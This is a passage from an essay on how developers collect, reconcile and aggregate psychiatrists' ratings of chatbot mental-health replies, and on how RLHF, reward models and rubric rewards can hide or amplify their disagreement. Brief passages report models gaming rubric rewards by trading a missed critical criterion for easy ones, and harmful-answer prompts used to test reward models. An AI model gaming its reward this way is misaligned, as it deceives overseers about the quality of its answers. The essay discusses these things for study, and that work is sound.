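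A lone dissenter could also change the others' minds with evidence. In one case, a radiologist measured the width of the heart relative to the chest and persuaded two colleagues who had called it normal. But in another case, the two panels discussed the same possible collapsed lung and reached opposite conclusions.

### When discussion produces conformity

Agreement among people who have just talked to each other is weak evidence that they corrected their errors. *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories* reports that agreement between people assessing research literature rose from 45% to 88% after discussion. According to the study, they corrected misreadings but kept their genuine disagreements. Conformity could also have produced some of the rise, because agreement was measured among the same people who had talked.

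*A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier studies in which several groups of reviewers discussed the same submission. Discussion increased agreement within each group, but agreement between groups did not increase and often fell.

Stelmakh and colleagues tested whether reviewers follow whoever speaks first in a discussion. At a machine learning conference in 2020, they asked either the most favorable or the most critical reviewer to open the discussion of each of 1,544 borderline papers. They found no evidence that who went first affected the decision. The reviewers had already submitted independent reviews and did not know one another's names, which may have made them less likely to follow the first speaker.

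Discussion can also push a whole panel in one direction. For *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, three reviewers independently rated the strength of published studies and then agreed on a rating. In 21 of 27 cases, the agreed rating was the lowest of the three original ratings. The reviewers took this as a sign that discussion identifies problems better than independent review. This is plausible for flaws in research methods, but a habit of deferring to the strictest reviewer would produce the same pattern. A safety panel with that habit could adopt Rater C's rule on disclaimers without anyone deciding it was right.

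### Would adjudication have helped the Stanford psychiatrists?

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have helped. The psychiatrists had already attended a calibration session, and much longer discussion might have made them conform. The interviews also suggested that they understood the rubric but held different principles, so to agree, one of them would have had to abandon a clinical philosophy. Finally, Rater B said "There's no blood test for a good response," but adjudication assumes that there is a correct answer for discussion to reveal.

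The strongest reply is the retina study, whose specialists also had long training and a written scale. Some of their disagreements looked like lasting differences in standards until they discussed particular photographs. The Stanford psychiatrists discussed practice answers but did not adjudicate their later disagreements. Doing so could have shown whether Rater C had used the harm scales backwards, which is unclear from the scores. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that further calibration might address some of the differences.

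This reply works for errors and definitions but not for norms. A specialist who missed a lesion can look at the photograph again, but rereading a chatbot's reply won't settle whether the chatbot should have disclosed that it was an AI. If Rater C had given in on that point, the panel would have reached a consensus without learning anything new. Adjudication is still worth trying if the experts are free to keep disagreeing at the end.

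### A collection protocol

A developer could collect judgments in the following order.

1. Supply the user's context. Show every rater the earlier conversation and any relevant facts about the user, such as age and country, since physicians disagreed more often when context was missing. If the test is about how a chatbot handles missing information, tell the raters so.

2. Ask the experts to state their approach before they rate. Jafari and colleagues recommend this so that developers can group ratings by clinical framework instead of collapsing them into one score. People don't always follow the principles they profess, so ask for concrete rules as well, such as when a harmless reply would still be unacceptable. Then include pairs of replies that test those rules.

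3. Hold a calibration session about wording and facts. If two experts understand a criterion in the same way but dispute whether it is right, record the dispute and move on.

4. Collect independent ratings and reasons. Use pairwise choices for ranking replies, keep the two replies similar in length, and ask whether the preferred one is acceptable. Use rubric scores when someone may need to audit or contest the result.

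5. Discuss the disputed replies, starting with anonymous written comments. Add a few replies on which everyone agreed, because the whole panel may have missed the same problem. Anyone who changes a rating should record whether the reason was an overlooked fact, a clearer definition or a change of principle.

6. Have a second panel discuss some of the same replies separately. If discussion brings the two panels closer together, it is probably correcting errors. If agreement rises only within each panel, conformity is a more likely explanation.

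7. Keep the ratings from before and after the discussion. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, the researchers reported separately that three specialists had agreed on 97.5% of cases before they began to settle the rest.

A hypothetical case shows why experts' reasons should be recorded along with their ratings. A 15-year-old tells a chatbot that a parent is violent, and later hints at self-harm. The chatbot gives a crisis line and suggests telling a parent, but doesn't mention that it is an AI. Three experts rate the reply from 1 to 5.

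| Stated approach | Rating before discussion | Rating after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-first | 4: nothing in it could hurt the user | 2: overlooked the violent parent |
| Engagement-centered | 2: the user won't tell that parent and may give up | 2: unchanged |
| Culturally informed | 2: doesn't say that it is an AI | 2: unchanged |

The experts' final scores match, but their reasons seem to differ. If the developer removed the advice to tell a parent, the safety-first and engagement-centered experts would probably accept the reply, while the culturally informed expert would still give it a 2.

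## Combining the ratings or keeping the disagreement

After collecting the ratings, a developer can combine them into one verdict per reply, or keep them separate and decide later how to use them. The standard practice is to average them. Jafari and colleagues argue that this erases legitimate professional views, but there are also strong arguments for averaging.

### The case for averaging

A good deal of the disagreement among raters arises because individual raters are inconsistent. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a review of more than 110 works on disagreement among raters, cites a finding that raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A psychiatrist might give a reply a 3 on Monday and a 4 on Thursday without having changed their view of safety. Storing both scores as separate opinions preserves this error, whereas averaging scores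 cancels part of it as long as the raters' errors are independent.

A constant difference in how strictly raters score also does no harm when the developer only wants to compare replies, because a strict rater who scores every reply lowers every average by the same amount.

A chatbot sends one reply, and a filter either blocks a message or lets it through, so the developer needs a rule that turns several experts' opinions into one action. An average is a simple rule that anyone can check, and the developer doesn't have to declare one group of professionals right to use it.

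Statisticians can improve on a plain average by giving more weight to more informative raters. Xu and Jurgens describe one such method, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, which estimates each item's true label and each rater's error rates together. But the method assumes that every item has one true label. Rater C gave nearly every reply the same score for boundaries, so the method would give C's ratings almost no weight, even though C had explained the standard behind them.

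### What an average of 3 means

On the Stanford boundaries scale, a 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role, while a 2 means the reply has no disclaimer and oversteps. Rater C gave a 2 to nearly every reply that Rater A gave a 4. Averaging those scores gives a 3, a rating neither psychiatrist thought was right, which describes a reply that has a partial disclaimer, such as "I'm not a doctor", but is still a little too directive.

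This matters most when the developer sets a standard. Suppose a reply needs an average of 3.5 to pass. If Rater C gives it a 2, Raters A and B must give it at least nine points between them, which means a 4 and a 5. Rater C's objection therefore raises the standard on the things A and B care about, but the reply can still pass without the disclaimer C wants.

The three psychiatrists may not have measured the same quality when they scored boundaries. Rater B's boundaries scores closely followed B's empathy scores, with a correlation of 0.901. For Rater C the correlation was 0.051, partly because C's boundaries scores hardly varied. Averaging B's and C's boundaries scores mixes something close to a rating of warmth with a check for disclaimers.

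Averaging does less damage when the developer uses the ratings only to rank replies. Rater C gave nearly all the replies a 2, so averaging all three raters puts those replies in the same order as averaging only A and B. That may be acceptable, but the order reflects the judgment of two experts rather than three. If raters rank replies in opposite orders, as in the crossed panel earlier, the average can follow a preference that most of them don't share.

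The rule for combining ratings can also change how safe a model appears. In Afrasyab's study, the two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70% of the same AI answers. A majority vote that included Afrasyab, who is also a physician, approved 54%. All three figures are accurate, but a developer that publishes only one is choosing whose standard to report.

### Five rules applied to the same ratings

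Medicine has a well-tested alternative to averaging. Researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles developed it in the 1980s to measure how often doctors overuse or underuse procedures. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) explains how it works. Experts rate a procedure for a particular kind of patient from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). They rate alone, meet to discuss the results, and then rate again without pressure to agree.

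The procedure is "appropriate" if the median rating is 7 to 9 and "inappropriate" if it is 1 to 3. It is "uncertain" if the median is 4 to 6, or if the panel disagrees, whatever the median. A panel of nine disagrees if at least three experts rate the procedure 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9.

In the next table, nine invented experts rate five replies to a user who hints at self-harm, using this scale. Under the mean and median rules, a reply passes if its mean or median rating, respectively, is 7 or more. Under majority vote, it passes if at least five experts rate it 7 or more. Under the veto rule, it passes unless any expert rates it 3 or less. The median and majority vote share a column because they always give the same result when the number of experts is odd and the pass mark is the same.

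| Reply | Ratings | Mean | Median and majority | Veto | RAND/UCLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, with disclaimer | 7 7 7 8 8 8 8 9 9 | 7.9, pass | 8, pass | Pass | Appropriate |
| Recommends a sleep aid | 1 7 8 8 8 8 8 8 9 | 7.2, pass | 8, pass | Fail | Appropriate |
| Warm, no disclaimer | 1 2 2 2 8 8 8 9 9 | 5.4, fail | 8, pass | Fail | Uncertain |
| Detailed coping plan | 6 6 6 6 6 9 9 9 9 | 7.3, pass | 6, fail | Pass | Uncertain |
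| Crisis number only | 4 4 4 5 5 5 5 5 5 | 4.7, fail | 5, fail | Pass | Uncertain |

Suppose the expert who gave the sleep aid a 1 knows that it interacts dangerously with a common antidepressant. Only the veto would block this reply, because under the RAND/UCLA rule one objector is too few to count as disagreement. RAND's researchers also tried a stricter definition, under which a single 1 and a single 9 counted as disagreement. That definition would have classified the reply as uncertain.

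The main risk of a majority vote is that a bare majority can override a large minority, as the warm reply without a disclaimer shows. The result also depends on one person. If one of the five supporters changed an 8 to a 3, the median would drop from 8 to 3 and the reply would fail, while the mean would drop only from 5.4 to 4.9.

With the mean, a few strong opinions can outweigh everyone else's. The coping plan passes because four experts love it, although the other five rate it only fair. An expert can also change the result by exaggerating. If one expert changed a 6 to a 1, the plan's mean would fall to 6.8 and the plan would fail, but the median would stay at 6.

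The RAND/UCLA rule is more likely to produce an uncertain result. It labels three of the five replies uncertain, each for a different reason. The panel is split over the missing disclaimer and unimpressed by the crisis number. Most of the experts are lukewarm about the coping plan, though a few are enthusiastic. A rating of 5 can also mean the expert couldn't make the judgment. A developer should keep the ratings next to the label, because a split panel and an unimpressed panel call for different responses.

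The definition of disagreement has sharp edges too. Fitch and colleagues give an example in which six of twelve experts rate a procedure 1 to 3 and the other six rate it 6 to 8. Only two of the higher ratings reach 7, and a panel of twelve needs four at each end, so the usual definition finds no disagreement. A newer test looks at the range between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings, and finds disagreement if the width of that range is more than:

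2.35 + 1.5 × (distance between the middle of the range and 5)

In this example the range runs from 2.3 to 6.0, so its width is 3.7. Its middle is 4.15, which is 0.85 from 5, and the limit is about 3.63. The width slightly exceeds the limit, so the panel counts as split. The limit is higher when the ratings lean toward one end of the scale, so a panel that leans one way needs a wider spread to count as split.

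After a panel finds a procedure appropriate, the method also lets it rate whether the procedure is necessary, which requires, among other things, that failing to offer it would be improper. This distinction could apply to the dispute over disclaimers. The Stanford psychiatrists might have agreed that reminding users they are talking to an AI is appropriate and disagreed only about whether it is necessary. A single score for boundaries can't separate these two questions, but a developer could easily ask both.

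### When refusing does harm

A veto blocks every reply that any expert considers dangerous, but the reply the chatbot gives instead may also harm the user. Jafari and colleagues point out that when a model refuses to engage and shows a generic disclaimer, a distressed user may feel dismissed or miss a referral they needed in a crisis.

Suppose a reply would harm 2 of every 1,000 distressed users, while a refusal would harm 5 who would otherwise have sought help. An expert who foresees the harm to those 2 can veto the reply. If the chatbot then refuses by default, without any expert having rated the refusal, 3 more users in every 1,000 are harmed.

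If the developer also submitted the refusal to the panel, an engagement-centered psychiatrist would probably veto it, and then nothing would pass. In the table, the only replies that pass are the ones no expert strongly dislikes, including a bare crisis number that no expert rated above 5. A veto therefore favors bland replies, especially as the panel grows, because someone is more likely to object.

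A veto works much better when refusing does little harm. Hardly any legitimate user loses much when a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious, so one biologist's objection may be reason enough to refuse. For mental health, a developer would do better to compare each reply with the refusal that would replace it. If an expert raises a factual objection, such as the one to the sleep aid, the developer should hold the reply until someone has checked the objection.

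### When votes on the criteria contradict the verdict

Rubrics add another difficulty because experts can vote on each criterion or on the reply as a whole. Suppose a reply is acceptable only if it is accurate and clear about the chatbot's role, and three experts judge it as follows.

| | Accurate? | Clear about its role? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 2 | No | Yes | No |
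| Expert 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel's majority votes contradict each other even though each expert is consistent. Two of the three experts accept each criterion, so the reply passes if the developer counts votes on the criteria. But two of the three reject the reply itself, so it fails if the developer counts those votes instead.

Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses the example of three judges who must decide whether a valid contract existed and whether the defendant broke it. The paper also shows that the problem can arise even when the final vote is unanimous. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Two of them agree that the danger is serious, two that the device would work, and two that the loss of pay is bearable, yet all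 three reject the plan because each doubts a different point.

A long rubric makes such a result easier to reach. If ten experts apply ten criteria and each fails the reply on a different one, every criterion passes by nine votes to one. The reply then gets full marks even though all ten experts think it should fail.

List and Pettit prove that changing the voting rule can't remove the problem entirely. No procedure can accept every rational combination of individual judgments, treat all members equally, decide every question in the same way and always give a complete and consistent result. A group has to give up one of these conditions. Courts and committees can, for example, vote on the criteria and derive the verdict from the results, ignoring their members' votes on the verdict itself.

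Averaging works better than voting here. In the table, the experts give the reply one, one and two points out of two, for an average of 1.33. Averaging the marks for each criterion and adding them up also gives 1.33. Voting on each criterion gives the reply two out of two, because it discards the dissenting marks. A developer that uses a rubric with many criteria should average the marks for each criterion or, if it prefers votes, also ask each expert for an overall verdict. If the votes and the overall verdicts conflict, someone should review the faults the experts named. When ten experts each name a different fault, one of those faults may be real and serious even though the other nine experts missed it.

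### Keeping the full set of ratings

The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to store every rating. Ratings of 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as ratings of 5, 3 and 1, but only the second set shows that experts disagree about the reply. Researchers can train a model to predict the spread of ratings, such as a 30% chance that an expert will object, instead of a single score. Xu and Jurgens find that the field is moving in this direction.

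The developer should also record which rater gave each score, under a code name if necessary. Pandita and colleagues note that standard evaluations lack lasting rater identifiers. Without them, nobody can tell whether forty objections came from one psychiatrist or from forty.

Even a complete distribution of ratings doesn't show who disagrees or why. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Jury Learning* that people who design a classifier need to know both, as well as how many disagree. One remedy is to label each rating with the rater's school of thought, so that a reply might average 4.1 among safety-first psychiatrists and 2.2 among culturally informed ones. If each school has several raters, averaging within schools evens out individual inconsistency and preserves the difference in principle between them. Xu and Jurgens describe a similar 2025 method for demographic groups, called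 NUTMEG, which estimates each rater's competence and predicts a separate label for each group.

### Jury learning

Gordon and colleagues went further and modeled every rater separately. Their system predicts how toxic people would find an online comment.

1. The system learns from a large set of comments how each rater tends to score them, using the text, the rater's past ratings and information such as gender or race.
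2. The developer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, divided equally among four racial groups.
3. The system draws raters who fit those seats and predicts how each would score a new comment. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition.
4. It combines their predicted scores into a verdict and shows the developer how the jurors voted.

It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict, which shows the developer how much the verdict depends on who is on the jury.

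The system's average error in predicting an individual's score was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on combined labels. It was also better at predicting the combined labels, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41 for the best existing classifiers. When 18 moderators of online communities designed their own juries, those juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the juries implied by the dataset. The moderators' choices changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

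### Newer models of individual raters

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition that compared many such systems on the same data. Teams predicted how particular people had labeled short texts, and the organizers compared each system with a baseline that always gave the most frequent label. The errors in the table are the share of wrong labels or, for tasks with a numerical scale, the average distance from the person's actual rating as a share of the scale.

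| Task | Raters | Ratings per rater | Best system's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 186 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 37 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 4 | 500 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Whether a statement follows from a text | 4 | 483 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

Only the winning system did significantly better than the baseline on irony. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of raters made the task hard. The number of raters can't be the whole explanation, because several systems beat the baseline on the sarcasm task, which had more raters and fewer ratings from each.

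The results for the two panels of four are encouraging for safety work, because a panel of psychiatrists would also be small and fixed. However, these raters had explained their labels in writing, and the best systems used the explanations, so part of the gain may come from information that a developer wouldn't have for a reply no expert has rated.

Examples of a rater's earlier labels helped the winning system a great deal, while demographic information hardly helped. The runner-up also relied on examples. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that language models could predict individual raters' labels from such examples, and that adding up the predictions gave a competitive estimate of how the whole group was divided. However, nationality and ethnicity did improve the predictions of some smaller models.

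Every rater in the competition's test data had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show whether a system could predict the views of a psychiatrist who wasn't in the training data. A model can also have a low error without learning what a rater wants. One that always predicted a 2 from Rater C on boundaries would be right 92% of the time, even if it hadn't learned that C wants a disclaimer. To check whether it had, the developer would have to test it on pairs of replies that differ only in whether they include one.

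### Testing the Stanford recommendations

Jafari and colleagues want every study to report its reliability, and every developer to disclose which experts' perspectives shaped a system. Both steps take little effort and are hard to object to. Their four recommendations about method need more scrutiny.

They advise developers to calculate reliability separately for each criterion, average the scores where it is adequate and use other methods where it isn't. By their own cutoffs, no criterion in their study reached "good" reliability even with three raters, so this advice would rule out averaging for all of them. But reliability can also be low for reasons that don't count against averaging, such as when the replies are all about equally safe, so a developer should find the cause before giving up on an average. The developer should also repeat the calculation for each model, since the psychiatrists'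 scores for boundaries deviated from their mean by an average of 0.921 points for GPT-5's replies and 0.758 for Grok-4's.

Their second recommendation, already part of the collection protocol above, is that experts state their clinical approach before they rate. Those statements would have been more informative than the Stanford interviews, which took place after the ratings and may have included some rationalizing. But when each school has only one member, as at Stanford, the school's label adds no information beyond the rater's identity. The competition results also suggest that people's past behavior may predict their judgments better than their age and gender do. The comparison is loose, because a clinical philosophy is a better description of a person than age or gender, but it is another reason to check stated approaches against actual ratings.

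The third recommendation is to treat disagreement as a signal for more conservative behavior or human review. In the Stanford data, the developer would often be escalating the same unresolved question about disclaimers. It would have to settle that question first and then escalate whatever disagreement remained. The topic of a conversation is also a weak signal, since the psychiatrists disagreed only slightly more about suicide than about ADHD. More conservative behavior can also mean refusing, which has the harms described above.

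A harder problem is that users send a chatbot new messages that no expert has rated, so the developer has to predict where experts would disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas had little success with this for HealthBench's physicians. Disagreement among AI models might serve as a substitute. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) had models from several companies label the same text and scored their disagreement from 0, when all chose the same label, to 1, when all chose different ones. It used the scores to decide which labels in a coding guide the experts should work on. Using models from different companies was important because agreement depended more on the underlying model than on the kind of expert it was told to imitate, so one model playing three psychiatrists would be a poor replacement for three real ones.

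But AI models may agree where experts don't. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of the samples in BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and cites earlier work in which models disagreed less than people did. Disagreement between models can help a developer decide which replies experts should see first, but agreement doesn't show that a reply is uncontroversial.

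Jafari and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experts whose approach suits the product, which might be a crisis hotline. This makes sense for choosing whose rule to follow, but a weighted average still mixes the experts' different rules. If safety-first psychiatrists get 60% of the weight and rate a reply 4, and culturally informed ones get 40% and rate it 2, the result is 3.2, which is again close to a description of a partial disclaimer. It would be better to adopt one school's rule on disclaimers for the hotline and apply it consistently.

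Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that weighting by context fails for general-purpose chatbots, because the developer can't know whether the next user is idly curious or in crisis. They call switching between approaches during a conversation an open problem. Jury learning is a partial precedent because it lets a developer seat more religious jurors when a comment is about religion. That works when the text reveals its topic, but a user in crisis may mention only wearing long sleeves in summer.

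### Whether keeping dissent only postpones the choice

Someone who favors averaging can reply that keeping the disagreement only delays the decision. However carefully the developer records the psychiatrists' views, the chatbot will either mention that it is an AI or not. Gordon and colleagues accept this, writing that no classifier can satisfy every user and "we have to make a choice". Their system still needs someone to choose the jury's members.

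A developer can make a much better final choice when it still has the dissenting ratings, even though the objection is right about that last step. If the developer keeps only an average of 3, nobody can later work out whether the experts agreed on 3 or split between 2 and 4. Keeping the individual ratings also lets it apply a different rule when laws, users or evidence change, without hiring the panel again.

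Separate ratings also show how often it matters whose standard is used. The moderators' juries changed 14% of verdicts. The proportion could be quite different for psychiatrists rating chatbot replies, but a developer can calculate it by applying each school's standard to the same replies. Its experts can then concentrate on the replies where the verdict changes.

Knowing why experts disagree about a reply can reveal an option that an average would hide. If one school wants a disclaimer and another worries that repeated disclaimers sound cold, the developer can write a reply that mentions being an AI once, in a warm sentence, and ask both schools to rate it. Both may accept it. An average of their original scores would have shown only that the first reply was mediocre.

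Sometimes no such reply exists, and a developer can then use "experts disagree" as an excuse for never deciding. Doctors face the same situation when a RAND/UCLA panel labels a treatment uncertain, because the patient still needs care. Researchers can use the label to see where a clinical trial would be most useful. To avoid endless delay, a developer can settle before the ratings come in who will decide the contested cases, by what date, and how the chatbot will reply until then.

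## Writing expert judgment into constitutions, rubrics and rewards

A developer can train a model on experts' choices between answers, on rubrics or on written principles. Each method handles disagreement among the experts differently, and a developer using any of them can settle a dispute without noticing.

### How a 60/40 split becomes 98%

Suppose a large panel of psychiatrists compares two replies to the user who wears long sleeves in summer. Reply A has no disclaimer, reply B has one, and 60% of the panel prefers A. Reward models usually learn from such choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which links the share of raters who prefer A to the difference between the replies' scores:

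share preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

For a share of 0.6, the score difference is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. The reward model still preserves the split at this stage, because anyone can calculate the 60% share from 0.405.

Next, the chatbot writes replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, so that the chatbot doesn't learn odd replies that merely happen to score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analyze the result it aims for:

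new odds of A over B = original odds × e^(score difference / penalty weight)

If the original model wrote A and B equally often and the penalty weight is 0.1, the exponent is 0.405 / 0.1, or about 4.05. The new odds are about 58 to 1, so the chatbot gives the majority's reply 98% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other splits and penalty weights.

| Share of experts who prefer A | Weight 1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.1 |
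|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | Over 99.9% |

The result also depends on how likely the original model was to write each reply. If it wrote A only 1% of the time, training with a weight of 0.1 would raise that share to just 37%, although most of the panel prefers A. Xiao and colleagues found that their original models often gave one of two randomly generated replies a much higher probability than the other, possibly because a longer reply is usually much less probable than a shorter one. These figures assume perfect training, and developers who stop early will see smaller shifts.

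A chatbot needs some policy on disclaimers, and nearly always following the majority isn't necessarily wrong. The problem is that nobody chose this policy, and the outcome depends instead on a technical setting and the original model's behavior.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the chatbot's replies match the split in the reward model. In their tests, this reduced a measure of mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57 for one model and from 1.16 to 0.68 for another. Matching makes sense when a model has to reflect a range of opinion. For safety, though, it would mean that the chatbot would tell a random 40% of distressed users that they are talking to an AI, which no psychiatrist on the panel recommended.

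### When there are more than two replies

With three or more possible answers, the reward model may not favor the one that most experts prefer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to one of the others.

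In an invented example, 60% of psychiatrists rank a warm reply without a disclaimer first, a brief reply with a short disclaimer second, and a long reply with a full disclaimer last. The other 40% rank the brief reply first, the long one second and the warm one last.

| Reply | Preferred to warm | Preferred to brief | Preferred to long | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
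| Brief | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

The brief reply gets the highest score, although 60% of the panel prefers the warm one. If the developer had left out the long reply, which nobody ranks first, the warm reply would have won. It would also have won if the 60% had falsely claimed to prefer the long reply to the brief one. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can have a reason to misreport their preferences this way.

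Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent systems discard the split before training and record only the majority's verdict on each pair. In this example the warm reply wins both its contests, so discarding the split changes the winner. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favors answers with broad acceptance over ones that divide people, and that its critics think it rewards blandness. A compromise may be reasonable for a split panel, but the developer should know that its data format affects which answer wins.

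### Scores that show disagreement

An ordinary reward model gives each reply a single score, which hides disagreement just as an average does. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to "hidden context", anything that influenced the raters but is missing from the data, such as a psychiatrist's school of thought. Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each reply instead. One version predicts an average and a variance, and another predicts a probability for each of several score levels.

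They tested it on a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters had chosen the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others. The models had no information about which instruction the raters had followed. In the average-and-variance version, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the training data covered only helpfulness, 77% when it covered only harmlessness, and 53% when it mixed the two. A developer can therefore take a low figure as a sign that its raters applied different standards.

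The researchers also used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model trained on the mixed data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged near the bottom of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

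The improvement came from judging each answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted scores, which is close to the worst plausible score. Predicting a range didn't help by itself. For a panel of psychiatrists, this method would give a dissenting school nearly a veto, with the drawbacks described in the previous section.

Developers also can't tell from pairwise choices how much experts disagree, because doubling every average score and every spread would leave the model's predicted choices unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that two absolute judgments per reply solve this problem. Suppose the experts judge whether each reply is at least acceptable (a score of 0 or more) and whether it is good (a score of 1 or more). If scores follow a bell curve, the shares of experts who say yes to each question determine both the average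 and the spread.

| Reply | At least acceptable | Good | Average | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Y | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Experts disagree about reply Y twice as much. Fang and colleagues mostly used AI models to make these judgments, but a panel could make them by answering two quick questions per reply. A bell curve poorly describes experts split into two firm camps, because their scores would form two separate peaks. A large spread is therefore a reason to check the individual ratings.

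### A separate reward for each school

If a developer knows which school each expert belongs to, it can train one reward model per school. This normally takes a lot of data, which a small panel of psychiatrists may not provide. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) treats each rater's preferences as a different mixture of a few shared components, so everyone's ratings help to model each rater. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) uses similar components without knowing who gave which rating, and estimates a new user's mixture from a few of their choices.

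Halpern and colleagues list four ways to use a set of separate rewards. A system can show several answers, combine them into a consensus statement, follow the user's stated preference, or pick one of the trained models at random each time. Most of these are poorly suited to safety work. A user in crisis doesn't need several replies to compare, and a user with a delusion may prefer the reply that confirms it. A consensus reply is more promising, provided experts from every school rate it.

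Separate rewards can also filter training data. The developer could score a batch of new replies with each school's reward model, train the chatbot only on replies that get an acceptable score from every model, and send the rest to the panel.

### Turning criteria into points

In rubric-based training, an AI grader applies a rubric to each answer, and the result becomes a reward. *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues, used a separate rubric for each prompt to train models in medicine and science. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation.

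*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common formula, in which desirable features have positive points and undesirable ones have negative points:

reward = (points for desirable features present + points for undesirable features avoided) / total points, ignoring minus signs

Suppose the rubric for the user in long sleeves has four criteria: the reply asks whether the user is safe (5 points), suggests human help (3), says that it comes from an AI (2) and makes a diagnosis (−5). The warm reply meets the first two and makes no diagnosis, so its reward is 13/15, or 0.87. A more formal reply suggests help and says that it comes from an AI, but doesn't ask about safety. It also makes no diagnosis, so its reward is 10/15, or 0.67.

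If Rater C from the Stanford study had set the points and given the disclosure 10 instead of 2, the warm reply would score 13/23 (0.57) and the formal one 18/23 (0.78). Training would then favor the formal reply, even though the criteria and the grader's verdicts would be unchanged.

A criterion worth few points can still have a large effect. Many developers have the model write several answers to one prompt, then reinforce those that score above the group's average. If all the answers include a question about safety, suggest help and avoid a diagnosis, their scores will differ only by the two points for disclosure. Training will then teach the model to disclose, even though the panel gave that criterion little weight.

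### Where a rubric hides disagreement

A rubric can hide a dispute when someone writes the criteria, assigns points to them, or decides whether an answer meets them.

If nobody from Rater C's school helps to write the rubric, it may have no criterion about disclosure. Developers increasingly have AI models write criteria, because experts can't write them for every prompt. Yang and colleagues note that much of this work assumes rubrics generated from reference answers are about as informative as ones written by experts. They add that nobody knows whether this holds where experts dispute the reference answers. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), three AI models write criteria independently and a reviewer keeps those that all three support. Two medical experts found the resulting criteria more clinically relevant than those written by a single model. But AI models can agree where experts disagree, so this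 method could drop a criterion that one school considers essential.

The formula for adding up points can also do harm. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that under a weighted sum, models learned to offset a missed critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. Their answers covered more points but were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged on physicians' criteria that weren't used in training. Grouping the criteria into areas that an answer must satisfy together raised appropriateness without reducing coverage. A developer that does this must decide which criteria can't be offset by others. Rater C would probably include disclosure, but Rater A probably wouldn't.

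The easiest of the three disputes to measure is whether an answer meets a criterion, which HealthBench's physicians disagreed about in 22.5% of cases. AI graders also make mistakes, such as giving credit when the required content is absent, which *MetaRubric* (2026) calls "vacuous credit".

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tests each rubric before training on it. The rubric has to rank answers in the order experts preferred, and its scores have to match human judgments of answers that were not used to write it. This is a sensible check, but it assumes that the experts agree on the order. If the panel is split between schools of thought, each school has its own order, so the developer should run the test separately for each to see whether the rubric favors one school by reproducing its order and reversing another's.

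### Keeping only the criteria that experts accept

One way to avoid these disputes is to train only on criteria that experts agree about. HealthBench has a consensus set for this purpose, including criteria on emergency referrals and responding to uncertainty. *RubricsTree* (2026) used this set for training and describes its criteria as unambiguous and agreed among physicians. Such criteria should make the reward more consistent.

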